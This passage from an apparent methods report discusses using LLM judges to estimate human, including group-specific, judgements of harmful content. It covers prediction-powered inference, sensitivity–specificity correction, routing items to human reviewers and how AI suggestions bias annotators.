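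Amin and colleagues asked 16 models to estimate what share of a group would call each DICES-350 conversation unsafe. Every model's error rose as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. Errors also tended to be larger for less common groups, for example for Black people than for White people.

Amin and colleagues suggest that models have seen less text by or about such groups, or that what they have seen is mostly stereotypes. But narrower groups aren't always harder to predict. Several models became more accurate when the group was narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education.

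These results don't show that people would have done better, because DICES has no data from people predicting another group's ratings. Some of the extra error may come from the human ratings. A narrower group has fewer annotators, and each annotator rated every conversation, so a few unusually strict people could shift the group's "true" share throughout the dataset.

A low error doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about a particular group. A program that always predicts 50% has an error of 0.04 on the comment that 30% find toxic, slightly lower than the error of five direct labels. It would do badly across all 120 comments, because many are plainly harmless or plainly toxic. But a model could do well on them by recognising toxic comments in general and predicting nearly the same percentage for every group.

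Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether people and models could predict the difference between two groups' judgements of each comment. When people estimated their own group's judgements, the predicted differences between women and men had a correlation of 0.27 with the actual differences. The best model's correlation was 0.34, which was not significantly higher. For men and non-binary people, the human correlation was 0.31, but the correlations for three of the models were only 0.05 to 0.08. A model can thus predict that a comment will offend most people without being able to predict whether it will offend non-binary people more than men.

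This human advantage is still tentative. The differences between people and those three models had p-values between 0.02 and 0.03, and chance can easily produce such values when 19 models are compared. GPT-5.1 did about as well as people when it used little or moderate reasoning. The non-binary group's true values rest on only about 15 direct annotators per comment. *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) adds some support for the human advantage, as none of the three small open models it tested consistently reproduced how groups differ in their judgements of hate speech.

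### How reasoning can shift the question

In Amin and colleagues' tests, models often estimated a group's judgement less accurately when they reasoned first. The researchers read the models' written reasoning about non-binary people's judgements and found that it tended to drift from predicting how people would label a comment to assessing whether the comment met the definition of toxicity.

For instance, one comment contained the phrase "men are trash". Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find the comment toxic, but 89% did. The model's reasoning was that the insult was aimed at men and that non-binary people are not men. The annotators presumably reacted to the comment's hostility rather than its target.

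Applying written definitions carefully makes a model good at judging whether content breaks a rule, but doing so can also make the model worse at predicting people's judgements, because people don't read a comment clause by clause.

Whether reasoning makes a model's estimates worse depends on what they were without it. On average, 63% of non-binary annotators found a comment toxic. Reasoning lowered the estimates of all three models. This improved the estimates of Qwen3 8B, which had averaged 79%, but worsened those of Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano, which were already too low at 61% and 59%. An improvement after reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model understands the group better, since one error may have offset another.

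Ni and colleagues provide independent evidence from a comparison between models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and conventional versions of the same models. Both kinds of model had to predict how annotators would divide over hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. In 85% of the cases the researchers inspected, the reasoning models' responses focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way. The conventional models' responses took more account of annotators' different backgrounds.

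But when Ni and colleagues asked the conventional models to think step by step, their predictions on those items improved in 70% of comparisons. So the problem may be training on questions with a single right answer, rather than reasoning itself. Newer models have come out since both studies. A project can test its own model with and without reasoning on comments that people have already annotated.

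### What the comparison depends on

Amin and colleagues could show that models predict women's judgements well only because thousands of direct labels from women already existed. A project that studies another group or another kind of content needs new human labels to check whether the result still holds. Amin and colleagues accept this and call for validation on each group. They claim that when a project has only a few labels per comment, a model's estimate can be the better choice until the project can collect more.

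They expect models to do best when the group is broad and varied, when the budget allows only a few labels, or when the available annotators would be outsiders. They would keep human annotators for small, close-knit groups, for groups that rarely appear in training text, and for decisions where the people affected should take part no matter how accurate the model is. Their evidence covers toxicity and the safety of chatbot conversations, and they warn against extending it to politics or cultural values without further tests.

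The scoring favours direct labels over the model. As Duan and colleagues point out, these labels are unbiased by construction because they come from the same pool that defines the true share. The model also has to match a "true" share that contains chance error. If 30% of a group find a comment toxic, measuring this with 15 people adds 0.21 / 15 = 0.014 to the model's apparent error. The model in the table would then score 0.0365 instead of 0.0225, and six labels would seem enough to beat it instead of ten. The scoring also can't reveal bias in the pool itself. If women who do paid tasks online judge differently from other women, the direct labels share that bias, and a model that was closer to women in general would score worse.

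An average also hides disagreement within the group. The 30% of women who find a comment toxic may include nearly every disabled woman and few others. Amin and colleagues reply that many projects need only an average, that their method extends to other summaries such as the median, and that an estimator that gets the average wrong is unlikely to get the others right. That last point is fair, but a model can predict the average well and still fail to predict how the group divides.

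A stable error is hard to notice. When five women give different labels, the researcher can see that the average is uncertain, but when a model answers 45% every time, nothing in its answers shows that it might be wrong. The training that makes models consistent may also increase their bias. Amin and colleagues compared versions of Gemma 3 12B from before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and behave safely. The later version's estimates varied far less (a variance of about 0.001, down from 0.033), but the size of its average bias rose from about 1 percentage point to 10. If many projects rely on the same model, the same mistake could enter all their datasets. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend regular human audits.

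An audit of the average bias doesn't need many labels per comment. Suppose a model is 15 points too high on each of 100 comments that 30% of the group find toxic. A project collects one direct label for each comment, all from different people, and averages the differences between the labels and the model's estimates. The standard error is

√(0.21 / 100) = 0.046

so a bias of 0.15 is more than three standard errors from zero, and the project would probably detect it. The audit would miss errors that cancel, such as estimates 15 points too high on half the comments and 15 points too low on the other half. The average biases that Amin and colleagues report have the same weakness, so a project also has to check each kind of comment separately.

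## Combining a small human sample with many machine labels

Researchers can use the same human labels to measure a judge's average bias and to correct it. If an audit finds that a judge's estimate of the share of harmful replies is 6 points too low, the researcher can add 6 points. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes this correction and calculates how uncertain the result is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, credit the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). An essentially equivalent correction from 2018, applied to the automatic text scores of the time, improved precision only about as much as collecting 10% more human labels would have.

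Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is useful when a project needs a rate or an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are harmful. It doesn't produce better labels for individual replies.

### The estimate and its error

The judge labels every reply, and people label a random sample of them, which becomes the validation set. Count "harmful" as 1 and "not harmful" as 0. The judge's error on a reply is its label minus the human label, so a missed harmful reply gives −1, a false alarm gives +1, and agreement gives 0. Then

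corrected rate = share the judge flags − judge's average error in the validation set

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 replies, and people label a random 400 of them.

| | People: harmful | People: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 40 | 8 |
| Judge: not harmful | 32 | 320 |

The average error is (8 − 32) / 400 = −0.06, so the corrected rate is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, or 18%.

This estimate is unbiased. Let p be the share of all such replies that the judge would flag and θ (theta) the share that people would call harmful. Over many repetitions, the judge's flag rate averages p. The mean error in the validation set averages p − θ, because randomly chosen replies have the same errors on average as the rest. The difference therefore averages p − (p − θ) = θ. This holds whatever the judge's quality, so even a judge that tosses a coin gives an unbiased estimate, though an imprecise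 one. However, the replies that people label must be chosen at random. If people labelled the 400 replies that users had complained about, the judge's errors on those would be a poor estimate of its errors on the others.

With n machine labels and m human labels, the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p) / n + v / m

where v is the variance of the judge's errors. Here 40 of the 400 errors are +1 or −1, so v = 40/400 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the variance is

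0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000 + 0.0964 / 400 = 0.00001 + 0.00024 = 0.00025

The standard error is the square root, about 1.6 percentage points.

People called 72 of the 400 replies harmful, so the human labels alone would also give 18%, but with a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400), or about 1.9 points. Reducing the standard error to 1.6 points with human labels alone would take roughly 590 of them. The judge has therefore saved the project about 190 human labels rather than 9,600, since estimating a rate doesn't require labelling all 10,000 replies by hand.

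PPI is more precise because comparing the judge's labels on the sample and the full set can show when the sample is untypical. If the random draw had included more harmful replies than usual, the judge might have flagged 14% of the 400 and people might have called 20% harmful. The human labels alone would then put the rate at 20%. But the judge flags only 12% of the full set, which suggests that the sample contains too many harmful replies. The judge's average error is still −0.06, so PPI subtracts this from 0.12 and still gives 18%.

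More machine labels would barely reduce the standard error, since their part of the variance is already tiny. Even with an unlimited number, it would be 1.55 points.

A refinement called PPI++ lets the researcher choose how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the validation set)

With λ (lambda) at 1 this is ordinary PPI, and at 0 it ignores the judge. Any λ fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased. The most precise choice is

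λ = Cov(human label, judge's label) / [(1 + m/n) × Var(judge's label)]

which is 0.0784 / (1.04 × 0.1056) = 0.71 in the example. It lowers the standard error to 1.5 points, so the 400 labels do the work of about 640. Ordinary PPI can be less precise than human labels alone if the judge is poor. PPI++ avoids this by lowering λ, although with very few human labels the estimate of the best λ is itself unreliable.

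Chen and colleagues tested these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' replies. They estimated how often voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using two judges and a random tenth of the human votes, fewer than 50 per estimate. For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the 90% confidence intervals from uncorrected judge labels never contained the true figure. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, but with so few human votes they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, so the estimates were unbiased but not very informative.

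### Whose reading the correction restores

"Unbiased" here means unbiased relative to the people who labelled the validation set. Suppose members of a second group label the same 400 replies and call 120 of them (30%) harmful, while the judge's labels stay the same.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies the judge misses | 32 | 76 |
| Replies it wrongly flags | 8 | 4 |
| Average error | −0.06 | −0.18 |
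| Corrected rate | 18% | 30% |
| Standard error | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 15% to 21% | 26% to 34% |

Each estimate is correct for the group that supplied its labels, and the intervals don't overlap. A company that hired only the first group would report 18% with a narrow interval, and it couldn't tell from its statistics that the second group's figure is 30%. Buying more labels from the first group would further narrow the interval around 18%.

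The corrected result reflects the annotators' interpretation of the guidelines instead of the model's. This is better than using the judge alone only if the project has recruited the people whose judgement it wants to measure.

When both groups label the same replies, the judge also has no effect on ordinary PPI's estimate of the gap between them. Its 12% flag rate and its labels on the validation set enter both groups' estimates equally, so they cancel. The estimated gap is therefore 120/400 − 72/400, or 12 percentage points, and comes entirely from the human labels.

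The rate's meaning depends on how the project collects the labels. If one randomly chosen group member labels each reply, PPI estimates the average share of the group that would call a reply harmful. If several members vote on each reply, it estimates the share of replies that most members would call harmful. If 30% of the group would call each reply harmful, the first figure is 30% and the second, with large enough panels, is close to zero.

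Mistakes in the human labels also carry over into the correction, as do distortions from forcing annotators to choose one answer for ambiguous items. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if annotators make mistakes, a judge's measured error rates reflect its disagreement with them rather than with the truth. The paper shows how to adjust for known human error rates if the annotators and the judge make mistakes independently. That assumption would fail if, for example, both misread a community's slang in the same way.

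Finally, the correction doesn't change the individual labels. The 32 misses in the sample suggest that the judge missed about 800 harmful replies in the full set. PPI accounts for these in its estimate but doesn't identify them, so a company that has to remove them still needs a way to decide which replies people should check.

### Estimating each group's judgement

A project can apply PPI separately to each group, reusing the same machine labels. But a random sample of annotators contains few members of small groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) proposes collecting more human labels from the groups whose ratings the model predicts worst.

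1. Treat each possible label as a pair, consisting of a text and an annotator with a known age, gender, education and so on. The aim is to estimate each group's average rating.
2. Have the model rate every text.
3. Collect a first batch of human labels at random.
4. Train a small program to predict the square of the model's error from the annotator's traits alone.
5. Choose the next pairs with probabilities proportional to the predicted error, mixed with some uniform chance so that every pair can be selected. Retrain the program after each batch.
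6. Weight each human label by the inverse of its chance of selection and apply PPI++ within each group. Resample the data to get confidence intervals.

The weights correct for the uneven selection. If pairs with older men had a 40% chance of selection and pairs with older women a 20% chance, each label on a pair with a woman counts twice as much as each label on a pair with a man in the average for older people. Without the weights, that average would over-represent the pairs with men.

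Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 offensiveness ratings and 1,000 politeness ratings from POPQUORN, the dataset behind several of the earlier findings about race. In each of 20 trials, the method had access to 200 human ratings, the first 100 chosen at random. The table gives the average error in percentage points for offensiveness, broken down by annotators' age, with GPT-5.2 as the model.

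| | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with a persona | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| Model alone, with a few examples | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| PPI with randomly chosen human labels | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| PPI with human labels directed to high-error groups | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The correction itself produced nearly all of the improvement. Whichever way the human labels were chosen, the 95% intervals contained the true average in 95% of cases, compared with at most 53% for the model alone. When the model alone was given a persona, its intervals never contained the true average for people aged 35 to 49.

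Directing the labels made much less difference. The number of ratings by people aged 50 and over rose from about 22 to 26, and the error for this group fell by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance in 20 trials. The error for the youngest group tripled. On politeness, the error for older people fell more clearly, from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average error across age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore recommend the method for improving estimates for the worst-served group, not for reducing the average error.

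The method can also undersample a group that a project cares about. It collected fewer offensiveness labels from Black annotators than random selection did (6.8 per trial instead of 9.0), even though other studies of the same dataset found that models match Black annotators less well than White ones. With so few ratings from a group, the program has little data for estimating the size of the model's errors. It also can't distinguish a group whose ratings the model predicts poorly from one whose members disagree with each other.

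Directed sampling helps only when the model's error varies enough between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues checked three more datasets and found little variation in two of them, one on irony and one on hate speech about Brexit, so they didn't run the method there. The hate speech dataset has only three annotators from the targeted group and three others. On the third dataset, about sarcasm, the model did worst at matching Black annotators. They used the method to collect 38% more labels from these annotators, which reduced the error for that group from 8.7 to 8.2 points. A team can make the same check with its first random batch before deciding whether to direct the rest. If it already knows whose judgement matters, it can set a fixed number of labels for each group.

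### How many human labels a judge can save

With the best λ and plenty of machine labels, a judge saves a share of the human labels equal to ρ², the square of the correlation between its labels and people's. In the worked example, this correlation is 0.63 for the first group and 0.50 for the second, so the judge can save at most 39% of the human labels for the first group and 25% for the second.

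Raw agreement is a poor guide to how many human labels a judge saves. If 5% of replies are harmful, a judge that flags 5% of all replies at random agrees with people on 90.5% of replies and gives the right overall rate, but saves no human labels. A judge that finds half the harmful replies, with as many false alarms as correct flags, agrees with people on 95% of replies and saves 22% of the human labels.

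Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a limit on these savings in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. Suppose a model answers a share b of prompts well, and the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers but on no more than b. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. No unbiased method that uses only the two sets of yes-or-no labels can do better. If a chatbot is safe on 95% of prompts, the judge must therefore agree with people on more than 95% of replies before larger savings are possible.

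This limit is most severe for well-behaved chatbots, whose failures are rare. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task, or when a strong judge evaluates a weak model. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with models from 2024, the judge saved more than half of the human labels almost only when it was strong and the evaluated model was weak. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no increased the savings somewhat. The same mathematics applies to any cheap substitute, including crowd workers from outside the group whose judgement a project wants to estimate.

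When comparing two systems, a judge saves human labels if it predicts the difference between their human scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences on the same inputs. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so even a metric that reliably scores the worse output higher can save labels once people have measured its errors.

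A similar calculation applies to the gap between two groups if a model makes a separate prediction for each. In Amin and colleagues' study, the best model's predictions of the differences between women's and men's judgements had a correlation of 0.34 with the real differences. Even if individual labels were as predictable as those group averages, using the model would reduce the number of human labels needed to measure the gap by only about 12%.

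Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the calculation around to plan a study. Let n* be the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge, and N the number of items the judge labels. Rearranged, Kim's formula for the number of human labels needed is

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human ratings without a judge needs 65 if ρ² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 items. However many items the judge rates, the study still needs at least (1 − ρ²) times the original number of human ratings, which is 60 here.

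Suppose the project in the worked example wants a standard error of 1.5 points for both groups.

| Replies the judge labels | Human labels needed from the first group | Human labels needed from the second group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 656 | 934 |
| 2,000 | 457 | 795 |
| 10,000 | 408 | 720 |
| Unlimited | 398 | 703 |

To estimate the rate equally precisely for both groups, a project needs far more labels from the second. This is partly because the second group's members call more replies harmful, which makes the rate more variable, and partly because the judge predicts their labels less well.

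Adding more machine labels soon brings diminishing returns. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) measured the quality of product search results. Adding 60,000 machine-labelled queries to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give on their own. The first 3,000 machine-labelled queries, or 100 per human-labelled one, produced almost all of that improvement.

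Projects can also save labels by having people check more of the content on which the judge is unreliable. Kim considers 1,000 items, half of a kind where ρ² is 0.8 and half where it is 0.3. Matching 200 human ratings takes at least 94 ratings, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. A plan that concentrates on the first kind needs 195. But the best plan saves little compared with sampling both kinds at the same rate. It saved at most about 13% in Kim's examples, and barely 2% when ρ² was 0.6 and 0.3.

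All these plans need a value for ρ² before the main study, usually from a pilot. A pilot with 50 human labels that finds a correlation of 0.63 is roughly consistent with correlations from 0.43 to 0.77, which correspond to saving between 18% and 60% of the human labels. Planning with a value near the lower end is safer, and labeling can stop early if the judge turns out to be better. The pilot should also come from the group in question, since using the first group's correlation to plan for the second would lead to far too few labels.

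### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

An older correction comes from medical screening, where researchers use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful replies it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless replies it passes. In the worked example, sensitivity is 40/72 = 0.556 and specificity is 320/328 = 0.976.

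The judge's flags consist of harmful replies it catches and harmless ones it wrongly flags:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With unrounded figures, the estimate is 0.0956 / 0.5312 = 0.18, the same 18% as before. But its standard error is about 2.5 points, larger than the 1.9 points from the human labels alone, because dividing by 0.53 nearly doubles any error in the numerator. A weaker judge would make the divisor smaller and magnify these errors more.

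Chen and colleagues prove that this estimator is less precise than PPI when people label a random sample and the samples are large, unless the judge is perfect. In their Chatbot Arena test, its 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, making them almost uninformative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, nevertheless recommend the method and work out when it beats human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half of the replies are harmful. If 18% of the replies are harmful, both must be about 90%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

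Their main argument for the estimator is that it still works when the harm rate differs between the validation set and the content being measured. PPI subtracts the judge's average error, which depends on how many harmful replies the judge could miss, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity need not change when harm becomes more common. The next table shows what happens if the company reuses its 400 human labels a year later.

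| A year later | True rate | Judge flags | PPI with the old labels | Sensitivity–specificity with the old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 18% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Harmful replies are twice as common | 36% | 21.6% | 27.6% | 36.0% |
| Harmful replies are subtler, and the judge catches only 40% of them | 18% | 9.2% | 15.2% | 12.7% |

In the second row, only the older correction gives the right answer. In the third, the judge's sensitivity has changed, and the older correction does worse than PPI.

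The third case is a real danger on human-sensitive tasks, because a judge's error rates depend on the content. The models in *StereoTales* underrated the harm of stereotypes about immigrants but overrated that of stereotypes about gender, so a shift in topic could change the same judge's sensitivity. Sensitivity also depends on whose labels define "harmful", and in the example it is 56% for the first group and 44/120 = 37% for the second.

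Reusing a judge's error rates across chatbots can give worse estimates than making no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judges were much better at evaluating Qwen's answers. Uncorrected labels from the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The sensitivity–specificity correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

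PPI is therefore the better default whenever people can label a fresh random sample of the content. The older correction makes sense when the validation set has a different harm rate from the target and there is good evidence that the judge's error rates are the same in both. The harm rates might differ because the company has to rely on last year's labels or because somebody added extra hateful comments to the validation set. If a project adds the extra comments itself and knows each comment's chance of selection, it can use PPI with weights instead.

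Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before sharing them across models, and notes that this reduces the saving. Checking them over time reduces it too. In the worked example, the sensitivity estimate comes from 72 harmful replies. A second set of 72 would be barely large enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 56% to 40%, and at a harm rate of 18%, finding 72 harmful replies takes about 400 new human labels. With those labels, the company could use PPI, which does not require assuming that sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

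## Dividing the work and keeping human labels independent

A statistical correction can't identify the harmful replies that a judge missed, so people have to find them. Since people can't read everything, a project needs a routing rule for dividing the items between them and the judge. The people who check the judge also have to form their own opinion before they see its answers.

### Accepting labels when the judge is confident

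The simplest rule is to accept the judge's label when the judge is confident and send the remaining items to people. A model's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any possible answer. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, tested this rule on ten tasks that programmers had rated. On one of them, judging whether a piece of code matched its summary, a model could take over half of one rater's work without significantly changing the agreement among raters, if it took the items it was most confident about.

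This rule catches errors only when the judge's confidence is low. On human-sensitive tasks, the confident errors it misses may be concentrated in one group's language.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that communities have reclaimed. The systems' agreement with the majority label of community members ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. On the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. Yet the models that explained their labels gave almost the same explanation on each run, and three gave identical explanations every time. The moderation system WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

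A model may repeat an answer only because its settings allow little randomness, so repetition isn't quite the same as confidence. Projects often use stability as a substitute for confidence when a company hides its model's probabilities, but here that would have led them to accept the wrong labels. The systems are now old, and community members barely agreed about the n-word, so no judge could have matched their majority label closely. Neither fact justifies WildGuard's labels, which would have suppressed all the reclaimed posts.

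In an invented example of confidence routing, a judge labels 1,000 posts, 100 of which use a community's own slang, and people correct the 200 labels with the lowest confidence.

| | Other posts | Posts in the community's slang |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 900 | 100 |
| Judge's errors | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| Posts sent to people | 190 | 10 |
| Errors that people correct | 70 | 4 |
| Errors left | 20 (2%) | 36 (36%) |

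Under the rule, overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94%, but people correct 78% of the errors on other posts and only 10% of those on the community's posts. The community's error rate is four times as high as everyone else's before the review and 16 times as high after it.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* reported a similar pattern in 2020 for classifiers that could decline to answer when unsure. Average accuracy rose, but it rose most for groups that already had high accuracy and sometimes fell for the worst-served group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models are often less certain about under-represented groups. A hybrid evaluation would then send more of those groups' posts to human reviewers, which helps only if the reviewers understand them better than the judge does.

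Passing uncertain cases to a stronger LLM judge instead of a person doesn't solve the problem. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a cheap judge that does this. On prose with no reference answer, every LLM judge in the study performed close to chance but was still confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 confident errors by the same kind of cheap judge. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger LLM judges was the same wrong answer.

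### Reviewing items on which judges disagree

Under another rule, several judges label every item, and the items on which they differ go to people. Nakamura and colleagues make the best case for it. In their seven more reliable tasks, they measured disagreement among 13 models on each text as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that chose one of the two labels. The result averaged 0.075 when the three human coders agreed and 0.250 when they didn't. Two dissenting models on each text would give about 0.250, and one dissenting model on every other text would give about 0.075. Disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find texts that also divide people, and reading those texts shows where a codebook is unclear.

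Reviewing only the items on which judges disagree misses the errors they all share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and 29 of those labels were wrong. A project following this rule would have missed all 29 and still had to review the other 681 pairs, saving less than a third of the work.

Ahmed and colleagues also proposed using agreement between models to decide whether a whole task suits LLMs, because it strongly predicted agreement with people on their software tasks. This doesn't carry over well to hate speech. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models compare human-written replies opposing hateful posts. Two of the models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 on which reply had the more coherent argument, but neither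 agreed with the experts at more than 0.21.

The format explains part of that gap. The experts had scored each reply separately, and the researchers derived the comparisons from those scores. About half of the comparisons were ties. When the best model also scored replies separately, its kappa with the experts rose from 0.25 to 0.35. That is still far below 0.76, so high agreement between judges is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

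### Content categories and random audits

A project that knows its judge is weak on a category of content can send the whole category to people, however confident the judge is. For the posts in the table, this would mean reviewing all 100 written in the community's slang. The rule catches confident errors and shared errors, but only in categories that somebody has thought of. The project also needs a way to recognise content in the category, which can be difficult. For example, a list of slurs will find posts that contain them but will miss a condescending compliment.

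The choice of reviewers matters as much as the choice of posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises earlier research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The bias came partly from the human labels the classifiers had learned from. When researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive. Sending such posts to reviewers who don't know the dialect, without telling them what it probably is, may therefore repeat the judge's mistake and cost more.

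A company might also have people review only what the judge flags. This removes false alarms but leaves every harmful item that the judge passed. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, where the judge wrongly called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless, such a review would have missed all 270.

All these rules leave some labels unchecked, so a project also needs people to label a random sample. In the slang example, people who review only the 200 least confident labels learn nothing about the other 800, of which 56 are wrong. If they also check a random 100 of the 800, they will find about seven errors. That reveals a problem but hardly shows whose posts it affects, because only about 11 of the 100 will be in the community's slang. A random 50 of the community's 90 unchecked posts would contain about 20 errors, enough to make the problem clear. An audit should therefore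 check a set number of items at random from each group or kind of content that matters.

*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind at a retailer. Automated judges had scored more than 2 million chatbot records, and four trained annotators labelled a stratified random sample of 12,980 without knowing which model had judged them. Each record received one human label, which may be enough to identify what a shopper wants but wouldn't show how people disagree about a harmful reply.

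Random audits are poor at finding rare errors. If an error affects one item in 100, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of containing at least one example. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 26%. Routing items to human annotators by category or disagreement can find such errors with far fewer human labels, but a random sample is still needed to estimate how many were missed.

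### How a judge's suggestions change human labels

A person reviewing an item could be shown the judge's label and asked whether it is right. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the labels. In the study, 410 crowd workers tagged excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from New York about the pandemic and vaccines, with 20 possible tags, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. Others saw a model's suggested tags as text, saw the same text with a note that it came from AI, or found the suggested tags already highlighted.

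People mostly followed the suggestions. The overlap between the crowd's tags and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, and telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Assisted annotators took longer, between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for unassisted ones, although they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident in their answers.

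Schroeder and colleagues then computed each model's F1 score, treating the crowd's tags as the correct answers. F1 combines the share of the model's tags that are correct with the share of the correct tags that the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Labels treated as correct | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From people who worked without help | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| From people who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

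The models' tags were the same in both rows. Only the human labels differed, and this made two mediocre judges look good. The substantive findings changed too. Independent annotators found four excerpts in which people based their decision about vaccination on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

The suggestions may have helped people notice tags they would otherwise have missed, since there were 20 to consider. The scores alone can't rule this out, but a project could test it by scoring each model against labels from people who had seen a different model's suggestions. If the suggestions merely help people find the right answer, those scores should rise too.

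This defence is much weaker when the label is meant to measure a population's judgement. If a disabled annotator calls a remark harmless after seeing that the judge did, the label no longer records what the annotator would have thought alone. Agreement among annotators won't reveal the problem, since people who see the same suggestion will agree more. The judge may even pass a replacement test because its own answers shaped the human labels.

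The experiment used crowd workers, older models and a task about themes rather than harm. Schroeder and colleagues think that experts, or people with ties to the community being discussed, might resist suggestions better, but this has not been tested.

### Letting people answer first

The most direct remedy is for annotators to record their own label before they see the judge's. They can then change their mind, for instance if the judge's label makes them notice a threat they had missed in a long reply. The project should store both of the annotator's labels. It can use the second to decide what to do about the reply, but only the first to validate or correct the judge.

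Routing can influence annotators even when the interface hides the judge's label. If annotators receive only replies that the judge flagged, they will soon expect every reply to be harmful. Mixing in replies that the judge passed prevents this, and those replies can also be used in the random audit.

If a project shows annotators suggested labels, it should also have people label a random sample without suggestions. The difference between the assisted and unassisted labels measures how much the suggestions changed people's answers.

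*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a prototype that divides the work differently, with people setting the criteria and a model finding where they apply. Dietz argues that people who check a machine's proposals tend to approve them, while people who have to give a long answer a single score without support get tired and change their standards along the way.

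1. A person reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, highlights the passages that matter and adds notes.
2. A model rewrites each note as one question that it can check in any answer. Dietz calls this a nugget. The person can edit the wording.
3. The person marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
4. The model shows which existing answers match the nugget, so that the person can correct a question that is too broad or too narrow.
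5. The model checks every answer against every nugget, and a program combines the results into a score.

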